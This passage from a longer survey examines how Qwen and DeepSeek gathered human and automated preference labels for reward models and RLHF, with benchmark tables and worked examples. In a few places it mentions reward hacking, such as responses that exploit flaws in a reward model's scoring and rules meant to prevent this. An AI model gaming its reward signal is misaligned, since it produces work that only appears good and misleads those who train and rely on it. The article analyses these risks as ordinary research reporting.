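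This first round needs a preference for every pair, unlike POLAR's pre-training, which needs no judgement of quality. Bai and colleagues don't disclose who or what supplied those preferences, or how many pairs they used. They contrast this round with the "quality annotations" of the second, which suggests that the first used a cheaper source. That source could be public datasets, website votes or AI labels.

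### Choosing prompts with 6,600 tags

For the second round, the team sorted prompts with about 6,600 detailed tags and sampled them for diversity and complexity. The tags evidently come from *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which Alibaba researchers had published a month earlier. They had ChatGPT read queries from public SFT datasets and write a tag for each intention it found. A request for a program that handles errors and produces output in a set format would get several tags.

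ChatGPT produced over 100,000 distinct tags, many of them near-duplicates. Lu and colleagues dropped those that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. Merging variants in spelling and word form reduced these to 7,157, and merging tags with similar meanings, such as "information request" and "request for information", left 6,587. They measured a dataset's diversity by the share of all tags it covers and its complexity by the average number of tags per query. Sampling for diversity and complexity keeps annotators from spending most of their time on simple, similar requests.

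People did little of the tag checking. Three annotators reviewed 40 cases and, by majority vote, found no errors. GPT-4 reviewed 4,000 cases, accepting 96.1% of those testing whether tags fitted their query and 86.6% of those testing whether a tag kept the same meaning across queries. None of this work involved comparing responses.

### From scores to preference pairs

Qwen models of different sizes answered the selected prompts using a range of sampling strategies. Annotators then scored the responses under what Bai and colleagues call "a standard annotation guideline", and the team formed pairs from the scores. Bai and colleagues also write of selecting prompts "for annotation by the reward model", which is probably loose wording rather than a reference to AI labels, since they describe the annotators' scoring two sentences later.

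Suppose an annotator gives the 14B model's response a 5, two responses from the 7B model a 4 each, and the 1.8B model's response a 2. These scores yield five preference pairs, because the two 4s are tied. Bai and colleagues don't give the real scale, the number of responses per prompt or the smallest gap that counted as a preference. It is also unclear whether one annotator scored all the responses to a prompt. If two people shared the work, the gap between a 5 and a 4 might reflect only a difference in strictness.

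The team found that varied responses made annotation easier and improved the reward model. This is plausible, since a 14B model's answer is usually easier to distinguish from a 1.8B model's answer than from another answer by the same model. The drawback is that pairs from models of different sizes give the reward model less training on close comparisons, which it has to make during PPO, when all the responses come from a single chat model.

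### What fine-tuning gained and lost

After each round, Bai and colleagues tested the reward model on two private Qwen datasets and five public ones. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the preferred response higher.

| Test set | After pretraining on preferences | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Helpful-base | 62.68 | 74.78 | +12.10 |
| Qwen, Helpful-online | 61.62 | 69.71 | +8.09 |
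| Anthropic, Helpful-base | 76.52 | 73.98 | −2.54 |
| Anthropic, Helpful-online | 65.43 | 64.57 | −0.86 |
| OpenAI summaries | 69.60 | 69.99 | +0.39 |
| Stanford, Reddit replies | 60.05 | 60.10 | +0.05 |
| PRM800K, mathematics | 70.59 | 70.52 | −0.07 |

Fine-tuning removed about a third of the reward model's errors on Qwen's Helpful-base set, so it ranked 121 more pairs correctly per 1,000. On Anthropic's set of the same name, it ranked about 25 fewer correctly per 1,000, and its accuracy on the summaries, Reddit replies and mathematics hardly changed. The model therefore learned something particular to Qwen's data from the human labels, and little that applied to other people's preferences.

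The results don't show whether that was the annotators' taste, their guideline, the choice of prompts, the language or the style of Qwen's responses. If the same annotators labelled the training and test data, part of the gain comes from learning their standards. InstructGPT's reward models lost 2.8 points when OpenAI tested them on annotators outside their training group, which is similar to the loss on Anthropic's set.

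Bai and colleagues take the results after the first round of training as evidence that the model generalises well to unfamiliar data, but that depends on what that round included. The model scored almost 14 points higher on Anthropic's Helpful-base than on Qwen's, which would be unsurprising if it had already been trained on Anthropic's public data or something similar. Fine-tuning on other preferences could then have weakened what the model had learned from that data.

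Helpful-base contains responses from Qwen models without RLHF, while Helpful-online includes responses from models trained with it. The fine-tuned reward model was five points less accurate on Helpful-online. This difference matters more for PPO because the reward model was less reliable on the kind of response that PPO produces.

Six months later, InternLM2's reward model, with its conditional prompts, scored higher than Qwen's on all five of the same public datasets. It led by only 1.1 points on Anthropic's Helpful-base but by 15.7 on the Reddit replies. Neither team says whether it trained on data from these sources, so the gap isn't good evidence that InternLM had better labels.

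### PPO, and what three annotators preferred

Before PPO began, the Qwen team froze the chat model and trained only the value model for 50 steps so that it could adapt to the reward model's scores. During PPO, they sampled two responses per query, which had worked better in internal tests. They set the KL penalty coefficient to 0.04 and normalised rewards by their running mean.

The team also mixed the original text-prediction training into PPO, as the InternLM2 team later did. This required far more pretraining text than PPO data. Giving the text-prediction training too much weight kept the chat model from learning the reward model's preferences, while giving it too little barely helped.

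For a separate human evaluation, the team collected 300 Chinese instructions on knowledge, language understanding, creative writing, coding and mathematics. They wrote some and adapted others from public datasets. Three annotators per instruction ranked responses from five models: the 7B model after SFT, the 14B model after SFT and after RLHF, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The criteria were helpfulness, informativeness, validity and "other relevant factors". Bai and colleagues report that the RLHF model did significantly better than both SFT models but worse than GPT-4. They show the win rates only in a chart and don't say how often the annotators agreed.

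The Qwen Technical Report also prints some of the responses with Elo ratings, which put the Bradley-Terry model on the scale used in chess. Asked to name Peking University's predecessor, GPT-4 correctly gave the Imperial University of Peking in one short sentence, and its answer scored 955. The RLHF model gave the same name but added the founding date, a list of early subjects and the 1912 name change, and its answer scored 1090. The gap implies a 69% chance that an annotator would prefer the longer answer.

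GPT-3.5 named the wrong institution but explained why its founders had created it, and still received a rating of 910. On these ratings, an annotator would prefer GPT-4's correct answer to GPT-3.5's wrong one only 56% of the time. A single question can't establish a bias, but the "informativeness" criterion encourages annotators to reward extra detail, and Bai and colleagues don't report response lengths. They also don't reproduce the guideline for the training labels, which may differ from these criteria.

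### Qwen1.5 names the methods only

The Qwen team released their next series, Qwen1.5, on 5 February 2024. In the release post, they name DPO and PPO as methods for aligning the chat models with human preferences but don't mention annotators, a guideline or any amount of preference data. They call comprehensive human evaluation the best approach in principle, but they used model judges because human evaluation is hard to scale and reproduce. They add that users of Qwen's web service and app preferred most of the new models' responses, but they give no figures and don't mention training on those preferences.

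A model card for Qwen1.5 once stated that DPO improved "human preference evaluation" but lowered benchmark scores, and that both problems would be fixed soon. In *Update README.md*, JustinLin610 deleted the passage and left only the statement that training used SFT and DPO. Even the deleted text doesn't establish that people did the evaluating, because the release post uses the heading "Aligning with Human Preference" for results from model judges.

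### Ranking for Qwen2

Human annotators reappear in *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, July 2024). The report describes "collaborative data annotation", in which models prepare the instructions and annotators judge the responses.

InsTag tags a large collection of instructions, and people correct the resulting set of tags. The team then selects representative instructions based on tag variety, semantic richness, complexity and completeness of intent. Qwen models make instructions harder by adding requirements. For example, "Plan a school trip to a museum" might become "Plan a school trip to a museum for 30 children, with lunch by noon and limited walking." Finally, Qwen models of different sizes write several responses, and annotators rank them by preference.

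If annotators rank four plans, the best one can become an SFT example, and the ranking can be used to form preference pairs. Unlike the 2023 method, ranking is not sensitive to how strict each annotator is.

But a ranking can't show whether the best plan is any good, because all four might make the same mistake, such as scheduling lunch for two o'clock. A score on a fixed scale could reveal this. The Qwen2 team was going to train the model to imitate the top-ranked response, so they required that response to meet "established criteria", which they don't list. It is also unclear whether annotators used these criteria to order the other responses, or what happened when no response met them. The Qwen2.5 report, published later in 2024, does list labelling criteria.

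### Preference pairs without annotators

Yang and colleagues found it hard to maintain annotation quality at scale, especially for tasks that require expertise, experience, care or patience. They therefore built automated methods for several kinds of task. Most of these methods produce both SFT examples and preference pairs.

| Task | What determines the better response | Produces preference pairs |
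|---|---|---|
| Selected instructions | Annotators' rankings | Yes |
| Mathematics and similar tasks | A correct final answer | Yes |
| Code | Tests that a model wrote | Yes |
| Instructions with checkable limits | A checking program that a model wrote | Apparently |
| Literary writing and role-play | No comparison: the team start from published works or character profiles | Not mentioned |
| Safety and values | Written principles that a model follows or breaks on request | Yes |

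For mathematics, a model generates several solutions to each problem. The team keep solutions as SFT examples if they reach the right answer and the model rates their reasoning as sound. They pair correct solutions with incorrect ones to create preference data.

For code, a model writes both the solutions and the test cases, and the test results determine the label. A faulty test could therefore mark a correct solution as rejected. The same approach works for an instruction such as "use no more than 100 words", where a short program can count the words. The program would reject a 140-word answer even if a reader found it much better written.

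Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025), also from the Qwen team, evidently describe this method under the name AutoIF. They generate unit tests along with the instructions and checking programs for quality control, and use the resulting data for SFT and both kinds of DPO.

For safety, the team compiled principles to follow and to avoid, then instructed models to write responses that either kept to these guidelines or departed from them. The instruction determines the label before the response is written, so a response written to break a principle can serve as the rejected side of a pair without any later comparison. The label may be wrong if the model doesn't follow the instruction, for example by producing a harmless answer when asked for an unsafe one.

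### Where each label enters DPO

Qwen2's preference training has an offline stage and an online stage. The offline stage uses DPO to train the chat model on a preference dataset compiled in advance. Yang and colleagues report that this dataset comes from both the annotators' rankings and the automated routes. A human ranking can therefore affect the chat model without a reward model in between.

In the online stage, the current chat model writes several new responses to each prompt, and DPO trains on the two that a reward model scores highest and lowest. These preferences are AI labels. The other responses are not used, so the training depends on the reward model's scores at the two extremes, where a response that exploits a flaw in the scoring is most likely to end up.

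Yang and colleagues don't say what data they trained the reward model on. If they used the annotators' rankings, human preferences also indirectly influenced the online stage. If they relied mainly on the automated pairs, the annotators' influence could have faded as training went on.

### How much human annotation is "minimal"?

The Qwen2 team describe their aim as "scalable alignment with minimal human annotation". They write that human annotation supplied the target responses and, through ranking, the preferred and rejected ones in the first part of the process. Automated methods then produced "a substantial volume" of further data. The team give no count for either part, so nobody outside it can check how little human annotation they used.

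Even a modest annotation effort could have supplied a large share of the pairs, since ranking four responses to each of 10,000 instructions yields up to 60,000 pairs. The automated methods could just as well have produced many times that number.

The report's figure of more than 500,000 examples refers to the SFT dataset, so it doesn't show how many preference pairs were collected. The SFT dataset covers skills such as coding, mathematics, role-play and safety, and probably mixes responses that annotators ranked first with ones that passed an automatic check. An SFT example can come from a prompt with six preference pairs or with none. Sebastian Raschka's 2024 review of Qwen2's training also reports 500,000 examples for SFT and gives no number for the preference data. He notes that technical reports generally give few details about datasets.

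In its release post for Qwen2, a month before the report, Qwen stated the same principle of minimal human annotation. The post lists automated methods for mathematics, code, creative writing and role-play, but doesn't mention annotators ranking anything. Someone who read only the post could easily have concluded that Qwen2's preference data involved no human comparisons. The Qwen1.5 post may have omitted a similar step.

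The benchmark results don't isolate the effect of the rankings either. The 72B model improved on its Qwen1.5 predecessor from 36.1 to 48.1 on Arena-Hard, from 7.28 to 8.27 on AlignBench and from 55.8 to 77.6 on IFEval. Yang and colleagues credit a better base model as well as better data and methods after pretraining, and they report no run without the human rankings. The IFEval gain is consistent with the automated method for checkable limits, since IFEval tests the same skill. But the 7B model scored 54.7 on IFEval, well below the 72.1 of Meta's Llama-3-8B, and the team planned to improve its training data.

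### The people behind the labels

The Qwen2 report describes its annotators most specifically when it discusses evaluation. For each of ten languages, including Arabic, Korean and Thai, the team invited one professional annotator who had specialised in that language at university to grade each model's responses from 1 to 5. Qwen2-72B averaged 3.93, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 3.98 and below Claude 3 Opus's 4.15. Claude led GPT-4o by 0.60 in Arabic but trailed it by 0.17 in Korean. Each language had only one grader, so that person's taste can considerably affect such results.

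Yang and colleagues don't link these graders to the people who ranked Qwen2's training responses. They also don't disclose how many people did that ranking, who employed them, how they were trained or which languages they read. At least some of their annotators probably had no specialized training, since the team write that they used published literature because skilled literary responses are difficult for annotators "without specialized training".

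The 2023 report has the same gaps, although it comes close to disclosing the volume of fine-tuning data. Bai and colleagues state that they trained the reward model for one epoch with a batch size of 64, so the number of training steps would be enough to estimate how many pairs they used. They don't give that number for the reward model, though they do for SFT, where 4,000 steps with a batch size of 128 amount to 512,000 sequences.

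## Qwen2.5 and Qwen3: published criteria, unstated human share

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* came out in December 2024, five months after the Qwen2 report, and covers models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It lists six criteria for labelling preferences, which the Qwen2 report left out. It also gives the size of a dataset built mainly from automatic checks, about 150,000 preference pairs, but not the size of the dataset that people helped to label.

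### 150,000 pairs from passed and failed checks

Qwen2.5's preference training uses DPO in an offline stage, then GRPO in an online stage. The team divided tasks between the stages according to what a reward model can evaluate. The offline stage covers mathematics, code, instruction following and logical reasoning, where a right answer often exists but is hard for a reward model to identify.

For this stage, the team used the SFT model to generate responses to a new set of queries. They checked the responses with methods they had already used to filter SFT data, such as running code and matching final answers, then paired responses that passed, as preferred, with responses that failed, as rejected. For example, if a query asks for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, one response might pass every test while another fails because it returns the largest number when that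 number appears twice. These two responses would form a preference pair without a person comparing them.

A query can supply a pair only if at least one response passes and at least one fails. In eight attempts, the SFT model would have a 99% chance of producing both for a problem it solves half the time, and a 34% chance for one it solves 95% of the time. The method therefore favours problems that the model sometimes gets wrong.

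The team added "both human and automated review processes" to make the training signal more reliable. A reviewer might notice that a faulty test had rejected a correct function, or that a response had reached the right number by bad reasoning. Checking a label that a program has already assigned is different from choosing between two responses. The team doesn't disclose how many pairs people reviewed, what they looked for or how often they changed a label.

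The figure of about 150,000 is a count of training pairs, and a single query may have supplied several. The size of the other preference dataset can't be calculated from it because the team's totals conflict. The introduction gives a total of 1 million examples for SFT, DPO and GRPO combined, but the SFT section gives more than 1 million for SFT alone.

### Six criteria for the reward model

The online stage depends on a reward model, and the six criteria applied to its training data.

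| Criterion | What a good response does |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Stays accurate and faithful to the context and instructions |
| Helpfulness | Answers the query usefully, follows instructions precisely, and is positive, engaging and educational |
| Conciseness | Gets to the point without unnecessary detail |
| Relevance | Relates in every part to the query, the earlier dialogue and the assistant's context |
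| Harmlessness | Avoids anything that could lead to illegal, immoral or harmful behaviour |
| Debiasing | Shows no bias over gender, race, nationality, politics or similar matters |

The team call these their specific guidelines for data labelling, and an outsider could use them to label an easy pair. Harder pairs need a rule for weighing one criterion against another, but the team publish no order of priority. If someone asks why their bread is dense, one response might name the likely cause in two sentences, and another might add a paragraph on how yeast works. The second response is better on helpfulness, which includes being educational, but the first is more concise.

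Conciseness is a significant addition. For the first Qwen models, the team had asked human evaluators to consider "informativeness", which may encourage longer answers. The ChatGLM team dealt with the preference for length after annotation, by balancing the pairs. A guideline that penalises padding is meant to prevent the bias in the labels themselves, but it works only if labellers follow it. The Qwen team don't report how often the longer response won.

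In their overview, the Qwen team list factuality among the qualities that are hard for a reward model to evaluate, and assign it to the offline stage. Yet truthfulness is the first criterion listed for the reward model's labels. The reliability of those labels depends on what the annotators knew and how long they had to look things up, and the team describe neither.

### Human and automated labels in one dataset

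The reward model's queries came from public datasets and a more complex private set. Qwen checkpoints from various stages of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning generated the responses, with varying randomness. Including reinforcement learning checkpoints makes sense because the 2023 reward model was less accurate on responses from models trained that way.

The team then created preference pairs "through both human and automated labeling processes". The simplest interpretation is that people labelled some pairs and software or a model labelled the rest. A model might instead have proposed labels for people to confirm, in which case the human contribution would depend on how carefully they checked. It is also unclear whether the automated process applied the six criteria. If it did, the published guideline may have served partly as instructions for a model.

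The team also added the DPO training data to this dataset. They don't report the total number of pairs or the share that people labelled, and the possible range is wide. If the dataset included all 150,000 DPO pairs and annotators labelled another 221,866, as many as in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, people would have labelled about 60% of it. With 20,000 human-labelled pairs, the share would be about 12%. Any additional automated labels would lower both figures.

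In the Qwen2.5 report, "annotation" doesn't necessarily mean human work. The team filtered SFT responses with "automatic annotation methods", which included a critic model and a group of model agents that scored responses together. They kept only responses that every scoring system rated as flawless. For Qwen2, annotators' top-ranked responses could become SFT examples, but the Qwen2.5 team don't describe using human rankings this way.

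For GRPO, the team reused the queries from reward model training and sampled eight responses to each from the chat model. Each batch held 2,048 responses, or 256 queries. The team trained first on queries whose responses had widely spread scores. This order is sensible because GRPO can turn tiny score differences into large advantages. But the reward model may give responses widely spread scores and still rank the worse ones higher.

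Preference labels may have affected Qwen2.5 before any chat training. The team filtered synthetic pre-training text with a "proprietary general reward model", among other tools. If that model was trained on annotators' choices, those choices influenced which text Qwen2.5 first learned from, but the team don't describe the reward model's training data.

### What the reward-model tests showed

The team compared their 72B reward model with three others on the public benchmarks RewardBench, RMB and PPE, and on a private set called Human-Preference-Chinese.

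| Test | Nemotron-4-340B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | Athene-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.00 | 94.10 | 88.32 | 91.59 |
| RMB | 59.83 | 64.57 | 73.98 | 68.71 |
| PPE, human preferences | 59.28 | 64.32 | 66.48 | 64.80 |
| PPE, tasks with checkable answers | 60.64 | 63.62 | 69.09 | 69.85 |
| Human-Preference-Chinese | 50.46 | 59.95 | 61.11 | 61.27 |

The model's reported lead on PPE holds only for the tasks with checkable answers. On the human preferences, which come from visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, Athene scored 1.7 points higher. A reward model trained on many pairs labelled by automatic checks might well show this pattern, but the results can't confirm the cause.

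Human-Preference-Chinese is the best evidence that the Qwen team were collecting human comparisons in Chinese at this time, at least for testing. They describe it as internally collected and different in kind from the training data, but they don't disclose its size, who labelled it or how often the labellers agreed. Their model's lead over Athene is 0.16 points, which could easily be chance even with 10,000 test pairs. Their model disagreed with the human choice in almost 39% of pairs, though some of those choices may have been matters of taste.

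The team conclude that tuning a reward model for one benchmark can make it worse on others, an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. They also found through repeated experiments that benchmark scores don't accurately predict the quality of a chat model trained with the reward model. They publish no figures for the second finding, but it agrees with the warning in *RewardBench 2*. A rise in benchmark accuracy after adding human labels would therefore be weak evidence that the labels had improved the chat model.

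From Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the 72B chat model's Arena-Hard score rose from 48.1 to 81.2, and the 7B chat model's IFEval score rose from 54.7 to 71.2. However, the team also increased the pre-training data from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens and expanded SFT, so the gains don't show how much the preference labels helped.

### Three sources of reward in Qwen3

Qwen3 is a series of eight models that can reason at length before answering or reply at once. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025) describes the last stage of training for the largest models as general reinforcement learning on more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. The rewards come from three sources, illustrated here with invented requests.

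| Source of the reward | Example of a request | How the response gets its score |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | List three rivers, one per line | A program checks the format |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with a reference answer | Explain what causes the tides | The model compares the response with the reference |
| A reward model, without a reference | Write a toast for my sister's wedding | The reward model outputs a single number |

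Rules are precise, and the team say well-designed ones prevent reward hacking. But a rule can reject a correct answer because its wording is unexpected. The second source is meant to avoid this, since a language model can accept "mostly the Moon's gravity" as a match for a longer reference answer. Its scores are AI labels, but people may have influenced them indirectly, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which gives the scores, had been through the preference training described above.

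The third source is a reward model that can handle requests with no reference answer. The Qwen3 Technical Report says that the team trained it by "leveraging human preference data" and that it made Qwen3 more engaging and helpful. The report doesn't explain how much each source contributed or which sources each of the 20 tasks used.

Two other details could be mistaken for preference annotation. While preparing the first set of reasoning examples, the team had human annotators judge the accuracy of responses to problems that QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, consistently failed to solve. This is a different task from choosing the better of two responses. The 3,995 "query-verifier pairs" used for reasoning each consist of a problem and a means of checking its answer, so they are not preference pairs either.

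Only the 32B and 235B models went through the full process. The six smaller models learned from the outputs and word probabilities of larger ones, so any human preferences in the reward model reached them indirectly. Without extended reasoning, the 235B model scored 96.1 on Arena-Hard, which uses a model as judge, compared with 81.2 for Qwen2.5-72B. On IFEval, it scored 83.2, slightly below the older model's 84.1. As with InternLM2, the score from a model judge rose sharply, but compliance with exact instructions did not improve.

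### How much "human preference data" discloses

The phrase suggests that people's preferences helped to train one of Qwen3's reward models, but it doesn't identify those people. They could have been annotators comparing Qwen's responses for Alibaba, contributors to a public dataset, users of Qwen's chat service, or visitors voting on a website. The team may have reused the Qwen2.5 dataset and its six criteria, but they don't say so. They list helpfulness, engagement and style as the aims of preference training, but these are qualities they wanted in the model, not instructions to a labeller.

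The "human preference data" in the Qwen3 report may include AI labels. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Qwen team and Fudan University published the same month, lists UltraFeedback among "open-source human preference datasets", although models generated its scores. If the Qwen3 team used the term as loosely, some of their data could also have come from models. The data probably includes some human choices, since the name would otherwise be very misleading, but readers can't infer the number or proportion from it.

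### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

*WorldPM* also shows how a developer can gather human preferences on a huge scale without commissioning annotation. Wang and colleagues collected posts from StackExchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), Reddit and Quora. They treated each post as a prompt, randomly picked two replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and labelled the one with more net votes as preferred.

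These labels reflect the judgement of many people who followed no common guideline. A voter may reward a correct answer, a funny one or the first one posted, and an early answer has longer to gather votes. Voters also do not have to read both replies, so each pair records two separate vote totals instead of a direct comparison.

To choose a source, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 800,000 pairs from each site. StackExchange gave the best results on all five test measures. On the human preferences in PPE, the model trained on StackExchange pairs reached 62.8% accuracy, against 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. Training on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics site alone did just as well, at 62.9%, which suggests that some of the qualities voters reward in mathematical answers also matter in answers on other subjects.

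The team then gathered about 15 million pairs from StackExchange and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them. The dataset is over six times the size of InternLM2's 2.4 million pairs and almost 68 times the size of the one in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, though a pair based on vote totals involves much less deliberate judgement than an annotator's comparison.

What improved with more data depended on the kind of test:

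- On adversarial tests, where the worse response sounds good but contains a planted error or misses the question, models of all sizes kept improving. Their loss fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data cut it by a similar proportion.
- On tests with objectively correct answers, the 72B model improved steadily. The 7B model improved on some and got worse on others, and the 1.5B model didn't improve on any.
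- On subjective preferences, more data brought no lasting improvement at any size.

The last result matters most for annotation, because developers need people most for judging subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Early in training, the 72B and smaller models relied heavily on length. Accuracy was already 82% on validation pairs where people had preferred the longer reply, but only 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the second group rose gradually as training continued. If a test's labellers favour long answers, a reward model that no longer does so will score badly on it.

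The team tested this explanation by adjusting for length and formatting. The adjustment considerably changed the results on Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4 labels, but hardly affected those on HelpSteer2, a dataset labelled by trained annotators under specific guidelines. Careful annotation therefore seems to produce labels that depend less on style. But more forum data didn't improve the results on HelpSteer2 either, which weakens the explanation because style can't account for it. The team acknowledge that the lack of improvement remains an open question.

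### Whether votes can replace annotators

The team also intended the forum-trained model as a starting point for reward models trained on conventional preference data. They fine-tuned 72B models on three public datasets of different sizes, with and without forum training first. The results below are accuracy percentages after adjusting for style.

| Fine-tuning data | Approximate pairs | Human preferences (PPE), without and with forum training | Code (RM-Bench), without and with forum training |
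|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.76, 66.68 | 60.75, 69.30 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.12, 66.94 | 67.32, 70.18 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.14, 68.93 | 72.15, 73.46 |

Forum training helped in every row, and the gain in code was largest with the smallest dataset. But the reward model still did worse on both tests with 7,000 pairs and forum training than with 800,000 pairs without it. The datasets differ in their prompts and labelling as well as in size, so these results can't show precisely how many votes are worth one annotation, but they suggest that votes work better as a supplement to annotations than as a replacement.

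The team also tested the method in their own RLHF system. They trained two 72B reward models on "in-house preference data", one starting from the forum-trained model, and used each in GRPO training of QwQ-32B. The chat model trained with the forum-based reward model scored higher than the other on all eight benchmarks, including creative writing (78.07 against 73.52) and code (64.51 against 56.63). The abstract reports gains of 4% to 8% on the team's private tests, but only three of the five tests showed gains in that range. The other two gains were 2.3 and 1.1 points.

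This experiment shows that the Qwen team had a private preference dataset in 2025. Wang and colleagues don't say how many pairs it contained or where the labels came from, so it could be the Qwen2.5 dataset, a successor or something else. They also don't say that Qwen3's reward model started from WorldPM, and the Qwen3 team don't mention WorldPM when describing the reward model.

They argue that reward models remain indispensable for subjective requests, and that progress there depends more on better annotation strategies than on more forum data. But they also write that models will truly understand human preferences only when developers stop teaching them "through conscious labeling". Their results more strongly support the argument for better annotation. Fifteen million pairs built from forum votes brought no steady gain on subjective tests, and the labels least affected by style came from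 trained annotators with a guideline.

### Agents in the 2026 releases

Alibaba's descriptions of its newer models emphasise training agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. A model card for Qwen3.5 highlights reinforcement learning across "million-agent environments" with increasingly complex tasks. Alibaba Cloud says it expanded these environments further for Qwen3.7, reasoning that an agent trained in varied settings will cope better with new ones. In such an environment, a developer can often reward a completed task, such as a repaired program, without asking anyone to compare two attempts. Alibaba may still use human preference labels, since agents also write messages and documents whose quality no simple test can measure.

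Alibaba (2026) announced its current flagship, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, on 3 August. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, a technical paper from the same month, covers the network's design. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Alibaba had not yet published a technical report for the flagship and lists its training data and methods as undisclosed. On the model card, Qwen highlights coding, professional work, research and long agent tasks. According to TechNode, Alibaba has since released an update, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, with further training for coding and office-style tasks.

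In the August announcement, Alibaba uses human comparisons as a measure of success, citing the model's fifth place in Text Arena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes between pairs of answers.

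## DeepSeek LLM to DeepSeek-V3: preference data without a collection procedure

The Qwen team published criteria for their preference labels but didn't identify the people who applied them. DeepSeek credits its data annotators by name, but none of its three main chat-model reports from 2024 describes a person choosing the better of two responses. The reports explain how DeepSeek used preference data in training but give very little detail about how it collected the data.

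### DeepSeek LLM: candidate responses, but no stated judge

DeepSeek published *DeepSeek LLM* in January 2024. The report is mainly about how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training data, and it covers preference training in one short passage.

After SFT, the team trained the chat model with DPO on preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, they collected prompts in several languages, covering tasks such as creative writing, question answering and instruction following. DeepSeek's own chat models then wrote candidate responses. The team built the harmlessness data in a similar way.

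The passage leaves out the step that turns candidates into preference pairs. If the chat models wrote four farewell messages to a colleague, for example, an annotator could have picked the best one, another model could have scored all four, or the team could have assumed that a stronger model's message was better. The choice matters a great deal because DPO trains the chat model directly on the labels. The team also don't give the number of pairs or the criteria for a good response. They found that DPO improved open-ended writing and barely changed results on standard benchmarks, which could happen with either human or AI labels.

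The report also describes a team of 20 experts from various disciplines who drew up categories of unsafe content and wrote questions to test the chat model's safety. This was evaluation work, which involves judging each answer on its own rather than choosing between two. The report doesn't link these experts to the harmlessness preference pairs.

### DeepSeek-V2: two stages and a weighted sum

DeepSeek had moved from DPO to GRPO by May 2024, when it published *DeepSeek-V2*. *DeepSeek-V2* reports that training on fresh responses clearly outperformed training on a fixed dataset in preference experiments.

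They split reinforcement learning into two stages because mathematics and code behaved differently from other tasks: the model kept improving at them over many more training steps. In the first stage, a single reward model scores answers to mathematics and code prompts. The second stage, which the team call "human preference alignment", combines three rewards:

$$r = c_1\, r_{\text{helpful}} + c_2\, r_{\text{safety}} + c_3\, r_{\text{rule}}$$

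Here $r_{\text{helpful}}$ and $r_{\text{safety}}$ come from two separate reward models, $r_{\text{rule}}$ comes from rules, and the three coefficients set how much each reward counts.

The coefficients determine how conflicts between rewards are resolved, which other developers left to annotators or to a conditional prompt. Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, response B scores 1 and 0.5, and both score the same on the rules. With both coefficients at 1, B wins by 1.5 to 1. If the safety coefficient falls to 0.5, A wins by 1.5 to 1.25. The ranking switches when the safety coefficient is two thirds of the helpfulness coefficient. The absolute size of the coefficients matters much less, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying all three by ten would leave every advantage unchanged. The team don't publish the coefficients or their ratios,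 so we can't tell how they weighed helpfulness against safety.

DeepSeek-V2 gives a source for some of the labels behind these rewards.

| Reward | Stage | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Code | First | Feedback from a compiler |
| Mathematics | First | Known correct answers |
| Helpfulness | Second | Not disclosed |
| Safety | Second | Not disclosed |
| Rules | Second | None needed, though the rules are not disclosed |

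For code and mathematics, nobody has to compare two responses. People may still have written the problems, tests or reference answers, but this is not preference annotation.

Helpfulness and safety are the two areas where human judgement would be most useful, and the two whose preference data has no stated source. The team write that they "carefully collect" preference data, filter it for quality and adjust the proportions of different kinds, but they don't describe a procedure for any of these steps. Their description is consistent with a large annotation project, a purchase from a vendor, a set of AI labels or a mixture. The name of the second stage doesn't identify the source either, since it describes what the training was for.

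The team trained the reward models with either a pairwise or a pointwise loss. A pointwise loss uses a label on a single response, such as "safe" or "unsafe", so some of the "preference data" may have contained no comparisons. DeepSeek-V2 doesn't give the number of pairs, prompts or labelled responses for any of the reward models.

### DeepSeek-V3: rules where possible, a reward model elsewhere

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, describes a model with 671 billion parameters. The model's reinforcement learning covers mathematics, code, writing, role-play and question answering, again with GRPO. The source of the reward depends on how definite the answer is.

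| Kind of question | How the response gets its reward |
|---|---|
| Mathematics with a fixed result, or programming problems with test cases | Rules check the final answer, or a compiler and tests check the program |
| Questions with a free-form reference answer | A reward model decides whether the response matches the reference |
| Creative writing and other questions without a reference | A reward model judges the response from the question and answer alone |

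DeepSeek-V3 scores responses with rules wherever possible because rules are hard to manipulate. In the first stage of DeepSeek-V2, by contrast, a learned reward model scored mathematics and code, even though its labels came from compilers and known answers.

For the other two kinds of question, the team trained the reward model from SFT checkpoints of DeepSeek-V3. Its preference data has an unusual feature: each example includes the chain of thought that leads to the reward as well as the reward itself. For instance, if someone asks for a toast to a retiring nurse, an ordinary label records only that response A beat response B. An example with reasoning might add that B is warm and well written but congratulates her on a career in teaching. (This example is invented, because the report doesn't reproduce any of the data.)

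The reasoning explains why a response won, which the labels from ChatGLM's annotators did not record. From labels alone, a reward model might learn that shorter toasts, or those with fewer adjectives, tend to win. The reasoning directs it to the actual error, which is the wrong profession. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says that this makes the reward model more reliable and helps to reduce reward hacking "in specific tasks". It doesn't name the tasks or compare the reward model with one trained on labels alone. The benefit also depends on the reasoning being right, since a model can learn to write a sensible explanation and still give the wrong score.

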